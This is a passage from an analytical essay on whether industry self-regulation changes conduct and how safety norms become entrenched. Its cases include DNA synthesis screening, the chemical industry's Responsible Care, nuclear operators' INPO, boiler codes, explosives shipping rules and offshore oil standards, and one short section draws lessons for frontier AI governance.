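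Two of the German firms' unfinished ideas have been revived. The IASB planned a shared database in which companies could record what was known about harmful genes, so that they would not each have to investigate the same sequence. Beal and Alexanian now lead a group of about two dozen organisations that is sorting sequences into those that should raise a flag, those that should not, and those on which experts disagree. In earlier work that the group is building on, reviewers agreed about 76.4 percent of the sequences they considered and openly disagreed about only 5.1 percent. The rest were too poorly studied to classify. The IASB also planned to certify suppliers every year. As a first step towards certification, two non-profit projects are running trials in which suppliers can test their screening systems.

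Beal and Alexanian hope that a certified supplier will come to support compulsory rules, since these would burden competitors that have neglected screening. This is the same incentive as in the theory of raising rivals' costs, but here it would serve a purpose most people would welcome. The rules could still hurt a small supplier that screens carefully but can't afford repeated audits.

### What the German firms achieved

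The most important part of the IASB code, human review, became part of the protocol that the dominant firms adopted, and they kept it after the government had endorsed a cheaper alternative. How much credit the German firms deserve is less clear. Lok reported that in their code they had mostly written down what had become common practice. Blue Heron, which helped found the IGSC, had reviewed orders this way for years and could have brought the practice into the protocol without the German firms' help.

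Blue Heron may therefore be the better example of an early developer that shaped a norm. But by 2009 it was one of the five leading suppliers, so it is hard to say whether its early start or its size mattered more, as it is with Ford and General Motors.

The German firms probably mattered most in the summer of 2009, when their public draft, which required human review, made DNA2.0 and GENEART's automated check look like a step backwards. Without that draft, the two companies could have presented their check as progress, since it would have been the industry's first common standard. This seems to me the most plausible reading, though much of the evidence for it comes from people who wanted the code to succeed.

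The small firms lost nearly every rule that would have let anyone other than the leading suppliers judge or change the screening. The expert group did not get control of the large firms' rules, and IGSC members did not have to undergo yearly certification or tests with fake orders. The large firms kept the practices they already followed and left out those that would have exposed them to outside checks. This outcome is much closer to the view that surviving large firms choose among early norms than to the view that early developers set them.

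One case is only weak evidence for the general claim, and some features of this one made it easy for the rules to survive. The small firms asked their larger competitors to do little more than they were already doing, at a time when it cost little. Five suppliers also held most of the market before the code was finished, so the code never had to survive the industry's consolidation. Tucker expected price competition to cause a major shakeout and thought that large customers would then insist on screening. AstraZeneca did insist, but the 24 suppliers that shipped the virus fragments evidently found enough customers who didn't.

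No one has been able to observe whether screening prevents attacks. Blue Heron had found no malicious customers by 2010, which could mean that screening deterred them or that there were none to deter. Because its benefits are so hard to see, screening is an obvious target for cost-cutting, and falling DNA prices now put it under more pressure than it faced when the rules were written. If IGSC members keep paying experts to review orders that earn them very little, even though no law requires it, that will be better evidence of an entrenched norm than anything that happened in 2009.

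## Do industry programmes change conduct? Chemicals and nuclear power

The effects of a safety programme are easier to measure at chemical plants than in DNA screening, because American law requires the plants to report their toxic releases and serious worker injuries. Researchers have used these records to compare plants inside the industry's main safety programme, Responsible Care, with plants outside it. The nuclear power industry has a stricter programme with a better reputation, but there is less evidence of its own effect.

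Both programmes followed disasters in industries that had matured long before, so they can't show whether small early firms shape norms. But they are a good test of whether an agreed norm changes what firms do.

### How Bhopal led to Responsible Care

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killing between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injuring many thousands more. Barnett and King collected managers' accounts of the aftermath in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. A vice president of Dow Chemical said the disaster had made everyone realise that a company with the best record in the world would still suffer if another company had an accident. Insurers became reluctant to cover anything associated with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public.

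The chemical industry was already losing public support. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Poor public opinion seems to be typical of industries that write such programmes. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that associations had imposed codes only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

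Canadian producers introduced Responsible Care in the mid-1980s. In 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), made it a condition of membership. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, and other industries had copied it, as Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop describe.

American members had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes of conduct, which together listed over 100 management practices. The codes covered community relations and emergencies, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the care of products after sale. They required firms to adopt these practices but did not specify the results firms had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required an "ongoing reduction" in waste but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply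 by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the firm had to check it. The association could expel a persistent offender, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote, and competition law limited the penalties it could impose. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied mainly on embarrassment, since executives of lagging firms had to face their peers at its meetings. Early critics doubted that this would be enough. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham 1994), a report for an Australian research council, identified collective action problems in the programme.

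### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox evaluated the programme using the Toxic Release Inventory, the federal record of toxic releases from American factories. Their data covered 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. The sample included 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members owned about a third of the facilities.

A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so the researchers weighted each release by its toxicity:

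E_it = Σ w_c · e_cit

Here e_cit is the number of pounds of chemical *c* that facility *i* released in year *t*. The weight w_c is 1 divided by the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that a company must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 100 pounds of arsenic would therefore score 100, while one that released 400,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 80.

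Large plants release more, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated E*_it, a plant's expected score given its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far the plant's actual score differed from it. A firm improved in relative terms if this difference shrank from one year to the next.

The firms that joined tended to be well known and, like the leaders Lenox described, large and focused on chemicals. They also tended to be dirtier than other firms in the same line of business. This is consistent with adverse selection, although firms may also have joined because they needed more help.

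After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own earlier record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison could detect an effect only through the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They were cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster than non-members.

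The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions. But after 1990 non-members began cutting faster, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped most by drawing attention to the firms outside it. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

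In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for the fact that firms choose whether to join. If the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to reduce, a simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also distrusted the output figures that King and Lenox had used to estimate the size of plants in earlier years, because plants reported them inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by 20 percent might enter the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

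Their solution relied on companies joining with all their plants. If local regulators force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana, so that plant's later record is a fairer test of the programme. The method assumes that Dow doesn't use what it learns in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana. If it did, the programme would probably look more effective than it was.

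Even so, the final version of the study, published in 2013, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. It covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year on average, so an increase of this size would cancel three to four years of progress. An earlier draft, which used fewer plants, found no average effect in most of its analyses and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in some. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

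King and Lenox suggest that a safety programme could make pollution worse by acting as informal insurance. A member accused of damaging the environment can reply that it follows accepted industry practice, and outsiders who can't tell members apart may stop pressing the worst of them. A firm under less pressure may then spend less on controlling pollution.

### Fewer accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result when they studied accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years, and 304 accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital.

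Member plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But after adjusting for which firms joined, the researchers estimated that member plants would have had 4.31 without the programme and 1.32 with it, a reduction of 69 percent. For accidents connected with process safety or with breaches of rules that the codes also covered, the estimated reduction was 86 percent. They found no statistically significant effect on fatal accidents alone.

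The 69 percent figure is probably too high. It implies that, without the programme, member plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members. The result was also significant only at the 10 percent level, so a programme with no effect would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. When the researchers compared members with similar non-members, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would still be a worthwhile gain, which they valued at $180 million a year.

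Firms in the programme had fewer accidents but polluted as much as before, or more. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that this is because firms gain more from preventing accidents than from reducing pollution. An explosion destroys equipment, leads to lawsuits and raises insurance premiums, whereas many of the releases on the federal list were legal. Preventing accidents can also be cheaper. It often depends on whether senior managers pay attention to safety, and the programme made chief executives sign an annual report and hear from their counterparts at leading firms every quarter. Reducing pollution usually means buying new equipment or redesigning a process.

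This partly supports the view that norms spread through imitation and professional pressure, because the association improved safety without inspecting anyone. But peer pressure seems to have worked only where firms also had a financial reason to respond.

### What outside auditors added

The association gradually accepted that self-assessment was too weak. It introduced a voluntary peer review in 1996 and announced a larger reform in 2002 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). From 2005 it required members to hire independent auditors, who visited their headquarters and plants. Every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

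When journalists asked the association about Lenox's research in 2002, it said it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King and Lenox may have helped bring about the reform. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits their research with directly helping the programme "achieve its promise".

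Later evidence gives that claim little support. In the published version of the certification study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at member plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants and found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used a similar method on 1,136 facilities and found no discernible effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

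The audits may have checked the wrong thing. They looked at whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, not how much pollution it released, so a heavily polluting plant with a good system could pass. The association had also never expelled a member for non-compliance. The law had changed too by the time the audits began. Laws and regulations covered 13 percent of the activities that Responsible Care required in 1988, and 75 percent by 2002. Non-members had to do most of the same things by then, so the programme could make less difference.

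That increase matters for which norms last. Within fourteen years, the law required all companies to do much of what the association had asked of its members. We can't tell from the figures whether legislators copied the programme or acted for their own reasons, but a company that disliked those practices could no longer escape them by leaving the association.

### What one firm's accident costs the others

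Responsible Care was also supposed to repair the industry's reputation, and it seems to have done this better than it reduced pollution. Barnett and King used share prices to measure how much firms' accidents damaged other firms. From newspaper reports, they collected 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They tracked the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations.

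The cumulative abnormal return for each accident is the difference between a share's actual return over the next five days and its expected return. If a share was expected to rise by 1 percent but fell by 0.1 percent, its abnormal return was −1.1 percent. An average accident injured three or four employees and cost the firm responsible about 1.4 percent of its value.

It could also be expensive for competitors with plants in the same branch of the industry:

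| Period | Average loss in the share price of other firms |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–89) | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

In the late 1980s, a company worth $10 billion could therefore expect to lose about $110 million because of another company's accident. This loss is direct evidence that the firms shared a reputation and suggests why large companies wanted a joint programme.

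The improvement after 1989 depended on which firm had the accident. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the association hurt other firms more than an accident at a non-member did, and afterwards this extra harm disappeared. But members were no better protected than non-members when another firm had an accident, so firms could benefit from the programme without joining it.

Barnett and King think investors became calmer because member firms gave out more information. Members held thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising and improved its emergency centre so that responders could quickly reach an expert on the chemical involved. Barnett and King also tested whether fading memories of Bhopal could explain the change, and found that adding the time since the disaster to their analysis explained nothing further. But only one industry went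 through this sequence of events, so it is hard to rule out some other change around 1990.

Publicity alone may have reassured investors. Yue and Ingram warn that an industry can improve its reputation without improving its conduct, which fits the pollution results well but the accident results less well. If members really were having fewer accidents, investors had some reason to treat each accident as a weaker sign of trouble elsewhere.

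### How nuclear operators police each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Electric utilities' shares fell across the industry, and Barnett and King noted in 2008 that regulators had not approved a new American nuclear plant since the accident. By the end of 1979 the utilities that owned reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Its founding chairman said the utilities had realised that an event at any plant would affect all of them: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this idea.

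INPO sends teams to inspect each plant every couple of years. The teams include staff from other utilities, who know what a well-run control room looks like. They watch people work, compare what they see with INPO's standards and give the plant a rating. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it shows them to the chief executives of all the member companies at a private meeting. An executive whose plant does badly therefore has to face peers whose own businesses that plant puts at risk.

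Poor ratings can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because the mutual insurer that the utilities own to cover damage to their plants takes INPO's findings into account. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, provides a backstop. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice disclosed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

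Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows how much INPO depended on the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant for years and pressed its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to run it better, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the company that it needed to change its corporate culture, and the chairman and the president soon left. Peer pressure that had failed while the plant was earning money became effective once the reactors were idle and the company had to satisfy the NRC before restarting them.

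Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Around 1980 a typical American reactor had several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s they were rare. No American power reactor has had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island.

It is much harder to say how much of this INPO achieved. Most chemical firms were outside Responsible Care, so researchers could compare members with non-members. But every nuclear utility joined INPO at about the same time, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note makes the effects of such programmes difficult to identify. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and utilities learned that reactors make more money when they rarely shut down unexpectedly. All of these would have improved safety somewhat without INPO. INPO's ratings are also confidential, so outsiders can't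 easily check whether low-rated plants improved faster after a bad inspection.

### Why the results differed

King and Lenox note that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, that regulation limited competition between those members, and that the NRC could punish a firm that ignored its peers. They emphasise the NRC most and suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". The two programmes differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Comparing accidents with pollution within Responsible Care is more useful, because largely the same firms were involved in both.

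| | Pollution at chemical plants | Accidents at chemical plants | Safety at nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the programme | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 | Largely the same firms | All nuclear utilities |
| Competition between them | Direct | Direct | Limited by regulation |
| How failure becomes visible | Yearly public figures | Required reports of serious injuries | Peer and government inspections |
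| What failure costs the firm | Often little | Damage, lawsuits, higher premiums | Possible shutdown |
| Result | No improvement, perhaps worse | Probably safer | Much safer, but INPO's share is unclear |

Members reduced accidents but not pollution. The number of firms and the competition between them were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. Industry bodies can control their members even when those members are numerous and compete with each other. The New York Clearing House did so by threatening to expel banks.

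Competition may still explain part of the difference between the chemical industry and nuclear power. A utility in Ohio loses no customers by teaching a utility in Georgia how to avoid a shutdown, and in the 1980s regulators generally let utilities recover the cost of safety work from their customers. A chemical company that spends more on pollution control than its rivals has to absorb the cost or raise its prices. The utilities' position probably made it easier for INPO's members to share what they knew, but Peach Bottom shows that it didn't make them accept criticism.

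Members of the chemical industry's programme did no better than other firms, even though anyone could look up a plant's toxic releases. Publishing this information had more effect when somebody acted on it, as investors did in 1989 when they sold the shares of heavy polluters.

That leaves the consequences of failure, which best fit the evidence from both industries. These need not come from the programme itself. Responsible Care did not penalise companies for explosions, but courts and insurers did. The certification studies suggest that outside checks achieve little without such consequences. King later reached a similar conclusion about self-regulation in general, writing that effective programmes use impartial checks and discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

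### What aviation and nuclear power suggest for AI

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager draw four lessons for frontier AI from nuclear power and four from aviation. They argue that industry consortia were key to improving safety in both industries, and that voluntary programmes could be important in AI because the leading developers have the expertise and resources to deal with new risks. They use the lessons to make five recommendations for consortia and two for national regulators. The consortia include the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and one convened by the US AI Safety Institute.

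Their evidence consists of regulatory documents, expert assessments, industry reports, incident statistics and case histories. Such evidence is reasonable for learning how these programmes operate, but it can't separate a consortium's effect from the regulator's. Airlines and reactor operators both need a government licence, so neither case shows how a voluntary programme would perform without that requirement. Responsible Care operates closer to those conditions and has a worse record.

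Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in some respects. Only a few companies train the most capable models, which should make it easier for them to inspect one another, and a disaster at one would probably damage trust in the rest. But these companies compete for the same customers, and a safety lesson may also help a rival build a better product. The United States has no agency that licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors, so an AI consortium that found problems as serious as those at Peach Bottom could not report them to a regulator with comparable powers. Reactors also change slowly enough for a rating to remain useful until the next inspection, while a developer may replace a model long before then.

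The chemical industry's record suggests that a voluntary AI programme would work best against failures that already cost developers money, such as a security breach that drives away customers. It would probably do less to prevent harms that mainly affect people who aren't customers, unless a court, an insurer or a government made the developer pay for them.

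## How a voluntary norm becomes hard to reverse

By 2002 the law required most of Responsible Care's practices, so American chemical companies could no longer escape them by leaving the programme. Writing a norm into law is one of several ways to entrench it, and these ways differ in who could later release a firm from the norm.

### From boiler insurance to boiler law

Steam powered much of American industry in the late nineteenth century, often dangerously. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in March 1881 that 170 boilers had exploded in the United States the year before, killing 259 people and injuring 555. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports that more than 2,000 exploded over the following decade or so.

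About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890. At 200 explosions a year, one boiler in 500 exploded, so an owner who kept a boiler for twenty years had about a 4 percent chance of it exploding. The true risk was probably higher, since fewer boilers were in use earlier in the decade. Owners were also raising the pressure to get more work out of their boilers. A typical engine ran at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and at 80 in 1890.

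The figures for 1880 came from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866. Hartford sold insurance together with regular inspections, and it could demand repairs or refuse to insure the worst boilers. It also saw far more failures than any single owner did, so it could learn what to look for.

For seventeen years no other American company specialised in this insurance, and the first rival, founded in 1883, soon closed. Hartford's customers therefore had no cheaper specialist to turn to, which probably made it easier for the company to insist on safety.

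Insurers could enforce boiler inspection only on owners who bought a policy. Owners who disliked an inspector's demands could go without insurance. No state had a legal boiler code in the nineteenth century, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*.

That changed after a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in March 1905. The factory had shut down its new boiler for maintenance and was using the old one, according to the New England Historical Society. The four-storey building collapsed and caught fire. ASME puts the toll at 58 dead and 117 injured. Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907, and its rules applied whether or not an owner had insurance. Ohio followed in 1911.

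State rules differed, so a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next, and a manufacturer that sold in five states could face five sets of rules. ASME started work on a common code in 1911 and published it in 1914–15. Volunteers from manufacturers, boiler users and government wrote it, after what ASME calls less successful attempts by others. States then adopted the code one after another, and many other countries came to use it.

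Each adoption made the code more useful to the next state, an example of increasing returns, and harder for any state to leave. A state that wanted weaker rules would have gained little, since manufacturers had already designed their boilers to suit the other states. An owner who wanted to avoid inspection now had to evade the state as well as the insurer. In many states, the law accepts inspections by insurers' own licensed inspectors.

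It is hard to say how many explosions the code prevented, partly because early and modern figures aren't directly comparable. ACHR News' *Maintaining Boilers for Safety* counted more than 21,000 American boiler and pressure-vessel accidents from 1990 to about 1999. That is over 2,000 a year, roughly ten times the annual number of explosions in the 1880s. But the modern count isn't limited to boilers, and an accident need not be an explosion. There are also far more boilers today, and they work at much higher pressures. Better steel and welding would have made them safer even without a code.

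Compulsory insurance does not always have this effect. Between 1913 and 1920, all but eight American states passed workers' compensation laws, under which employers insured their workers against injury. *Liberalism at Work*, a history of American workplace safety policy, describes how smaller manufacturers almost defeated the idea because they feared the cost would put them at a disadvantage. They changed their minds after larger firms agreed to pool risks with them, which the larger firms wouldn't have done if they had mainly wanted to burden their rivals.

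The insurance then did little to prevent injuries. Studies from the 1960s and early 1970s found that only a minority of employers paid premiums based on their own accident records. For the rest, a dangerous workshop cost about as much to insure as a safe one. Boiler insurers inspected each boiler and could refuse to cover it, which is probably why they had more influence on safety.

### How a private bureau wrote federal rules

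Dynamite sometimes exploded while being carried by rail. The Pennsylvania Railroad, which seems to have had more explosives makers on its lines than any other railway, wrote some of the first rules for carrying it. Aldrich (2002), in *Regulating Transportation of Hazardous Substances*, found that the company then pressed for industry-wide rules because its own were hard to enforce and competition made them costly. A railway that refused a badly packed crate could lose the business to a less careful competitor, and might still have to haul the crate later when a connecting line handed over the car.

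In May 1905 a train carrying blasting powder exploded near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, killing at least 20 people. The American Railway Association drew up common rules that year, then set up a Bureau of Explosives under an army ordnance officer, B. W. Dunn. The Association of American Railroads' *AAR Bureau of Explosives (BOE)* dates the bureau to 1907 and calls it a "self-policing agency". Nobody opposed the rules, and Aldrich thinks this was probably because they were voluntary and left most of the work to the companies that shipped explosives.

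The bureau had experts but no legal power. In May 1908 the U.S. Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had few experts, 90 days to write binding rules for every railway carrying explosives between states. The rules had to follow "the best known practicable means for securing safety in transit". A small agency with so little time was likely to adopt existing technical rules, and the commission did. Anyone who knowingly broke them could be fined $2,000 or imprisoned for eighteen months.

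This case suggests that a norm can survive without outsiders demanding it. Aldrich found little sign that the popular press or the unions were interested in the issue. Railway operations killed or injured more than 120,000 people in 1907, and explosives accounted for only 132 of them. The pressure for a law came mainly from the railways. The Pennsylvania had started the practice early and was one of the country's largest companies, but it couldn't maintain the practice alone. It needed the government to enforce the rules and worked hard to make that happen.

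Once the rules had legal force, they spread to industries that had no part in writing them. In 1921 the U.S. Congress extended them to shippers, to transport by water, and to other dangerous goods such as compressed gases and poisons. It also expressly allowed the commission to use the bureau's services. According to *Hazardous Materials Transportation Regulations*, a 1986 chapter by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the commission gave the bureau extensive power to make and enforce rules. The government extended the commission's authority to trucks in the 1930s. Aviation officials adopted its rules wholesale in the early 1940s, so airlines inherited practices that railwaymen had developed before airlines existed.

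Explosives makers responded in 1913 by forming their own organisation, the Institute of Makers of Explosives (IME), partly to deal with the bureau as a group. The institute now writes its own safety guidance, and IME's *Federal Regulations* states that several of the institute's publications have become part of federal rules.

### How courts bind firms that never agreed

In March 1928, the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a storm off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, while other tugs on the same route had heard the forecast and taken shelter. The case reached a federal appeals court in 1932, where Judge Learned Hand found that only one company supplied its tugs with radio receivers. The others left it to their crews to bring their own.

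Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He accepted that an industry's usual practice is normally good evidence of reasonable care, but insisted that courts have the final say on what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, so the owner was careless not to provide one, no matter how many other tugs went without.

In a later case, in 1947, Hand put this kind of reasoning as a formula. A firm is careless if it omits a precaution for which

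B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a radio costs $100 a year and lowers the annual chance of losing a $25,000 barge by 1 percentage point. The radio would save $250 a year on average, so an owner should buy one. The formula does not include how many other owners have radios.

This gives an early developer a kind of influence that the cascade models leave out. In Granovetter's model, a practice that only one firm follows has failed to spread, but a court may still hold other firms to it. Although the company that supplied radios had not persuaded the rest of the industry to copy it, it had shown that the practice was possible and affordable, which made it much harder for anyone else to defend going without.

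The effect is limited because courts can act only after someone has suffered a loss and sued, and they will be slower to fault a firm for omitting a precaution that is expensive or has uncertain benefits. Litigation can also help fix a low standard in place. *Liberalism at Work* recounts that the body now called the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) wrote product-safety standards from the late 1920s, which manufacturers adopted and used to defend themselves in court. If meeting a standard improves a firm's defence, the firm has a reason to want one and to keep it easy to meet.

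### Rules that cite a private standard

A regulator can adopt a technical standard by naming the document and requiring firms to follow it, a method called incorporation by reference. The document then has the force of law, although a private body wrote it. States have used this method for the ASME boiler code. For a small agency, it is much cheaper than writing hundreds of pages of engineering rules.

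Writing a voluntary standard into law makes the practice difficult to change. American federal rules adopt a particular edition of a standard, so firms remain legally bound to that edition until the agency amends its rules, even if the committee has since improved the standard. Whoever controls the committee also gains a share of the government's power and can misuse it against competitors.

The largest use of this approach followed the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The act created a federal agency, OSHA, and gave it two years to adopt existing consensus standards without the usual hearings. Many of these standards came from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). In the late 1960s only 6 trade unions could take part in ANSI's committees, compared with 160 trade associations, so the workers the standards were supposed to protect had little say in them.

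OSHA also based many of its toxic substance limits on figures from a group of government hygienists that was unusually independent of industry. Companies had generally ignored the group's limits, so the law made some practices compulsory that had never been safety norms. A government can therefore entrench a practice before companies have widely adopted it.

### Buyers, training and shared equipment

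The American federal government has used its purchases to impose safety practices. Under the Walsh-Healey Act of 1936, companies that wanted federal contracts had to meet standards for working conditions, and the Department of Labor used ANSI's standards for this. Federal contracting grew greatly during and after the Second World War. This growth, together with other laws, brought more than half of American workers under the department's authority by the late 1960s.

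The contract rules gave the norm strong protection on paper, but the department had only 23 people to enforce them and inspected fewer than 5 percent of the workplaces they covered each year. In the 1969 fiscal year, 95 percent of the establishments it inspected were breaking its standards, and it penalised two firms. Inspectors may have concentrated on the worst workplaces, so the average may have been better. Even so, with so few inspections and penalties, a company had little to fear from ignoring the standards, and the contract terms were no harder to abandon than a custom.

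Professional training entrenches a norm more slowly. Since 1919 the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, founded by state officials, has set common requirements for boiler inspectors. Inspectors learn the ASME code to qualify and then apply it for the rest of their careers. By 1969 the states employed about 1,800 safety inspectors, and nearly a fifth of them checked boilers, elevators and fire hazards. Replacing the code would mean retraining inspectors, and many would probably resist because their expertise would lose its value.

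Shared equipment can keep a practice in place even when nobody enforces it. On a train with air brakes, a pipe carries compressed air through every car. A car without the pipe cuts off the brakes of every car behind it, so other railways have good reason to refuse it. The Federal Railroad Administration notes that in 1958 Congress directed the Interstate Commerce Commission to adopt the railway association's own brake rules. By then no railway could easily have gone back to hand brakes, whatever the law required. The law mattered more for practices that the equipment didn't enforce, such as regular inspection and maintenance.

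### Weak, outdated and abandoned norms

All of these routes can preserve a bad norm as easily as a good one. *Liberalism at Work* describes the standards that existed before OSHA as loose and outdated, and the agency turned many of them into law in its quick start. The early rulebook specified the shape of toilet seats. OSHA revoked 928 provisions in 1978 because they did little for safety.

OSHA found it easier to remove trivial rules than to strengthen weak ones. In 1971 it had adopted its original limits on toxic substances in one quick decision. In 1989 it tried to update its limits on several hundred substances at once, but a federal appeals court struck down the new limits in 1992, holding that the agency had to justify each of them separately. Many of the 1971 limits therefore stayed in force for decades, long after the hygienists who first proposed them had recommended stricter ones.

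The explosives rules had a different weakness. Because the law banned any shipment that the Interstate Commerce Commission had not authorised, each new substance or container needed a special permit, and many permits later became general rules. The rules grew into a long list of detailed specifications for particular boxes, drums and cylinders. A manufacturer with a better container had to wait for permission to use it. In 1968 federal officials proposed replacing the specifications with performance standards, which would state what a container had to withstand and let manufacturers decide how to build it. The government did not adopt them until 1990.

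The Bureau of Explosives itself lost its official powers after about seventy years. In 1973 a cargo jet carrying several tons of hazardous materials crashed, and investigators found that companies widely ignored the rules, which were complicated and divided among several agencies. Congress passed a new law in 1975 that put the Secretary of Transportation in charge, and in 1978 the department began to take back the powers the bureau had accumulated. The Materials Transportation Bureau's *Hazardous Materials Regulations; Withdrawal of Certain Bureau of Explosives Delegations of Authority* (1980) removed nearly all that remained. A government official would now approve each new explosive, although the bureau could still test it.

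The change attracted few comments, and most of the objections concerned delays and appeals. According to the proposal in the Federal Register (1979), the change would have little or no economic impact, since a firm would only send its test results to a different office for final approval. Permissions that the Bureau of Explosives had already granted remained valid under the Materials Transportation Bureau's *Approvals/Authorizations Issued by the Bureau of Explosives*.

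The government took control of the rules away from the railways without disturbing much of what firms did every day. Thousands of companies had designed their packaging around the rules, but very few depended on the bureau being the one to set them. An industry body can therefore lose its authority over a norm even when the norm itself lasts.

### How Norway and the United States update offshore standards

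Offshore oil regulators also rely heavily on standards that the industry writes, and they have tried different ways of keeping them current. Norway changed its approach after the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform for oil workers, capsized in 1980 and killed 123 people. Its regulations now mostly state what a company's safety systems must achieve. Separate, non-binding guidelines recommend industry standards, including a Norwegian series called NORSOK. A company can use another method, but it must show that the method is at least as safe.

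Under this arrangement, the regulator can recommend a newer standard without rewriting the regulation, and a company can use better equipment before a committee has approved it. Unions and employers meet the regulator regularly to discuss changes, so workers have a say they lacked at ANSI.

The United States incorporated many standards from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main lobbying organisation, into its regulations. This made the standards binding, but regulators had to issue a new rule to adopt each update. A presidential commission later concluded that the API's lobbying role compromised its ability to set reliable safety standards.

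One important American Petroleum Institute (API) practice, a system for managing safety across a company's offshore operations, was voluntary from the early 1990s. Regulators spent years considering whether to require it. They made it compulsory in October 2010, six months after the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history.

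The comparison doesn't prove that Norway's waters are safer. Norway has fewer companies to supervise, stronger unions and a large state-owned producer. It also nearly had a serious blowout at the Gullfaks C platform in May 2010. Norway's method also requires more expertise from the regulator, because officials must be able to judge a company's claim that an unusual design is as safe as the standard one. If they can't, flexible rules may let a firm do less while appearing to comply. An agency with few experts may reasonably prefer fixed standards, if it can easily update them.

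### What entrenchment requires

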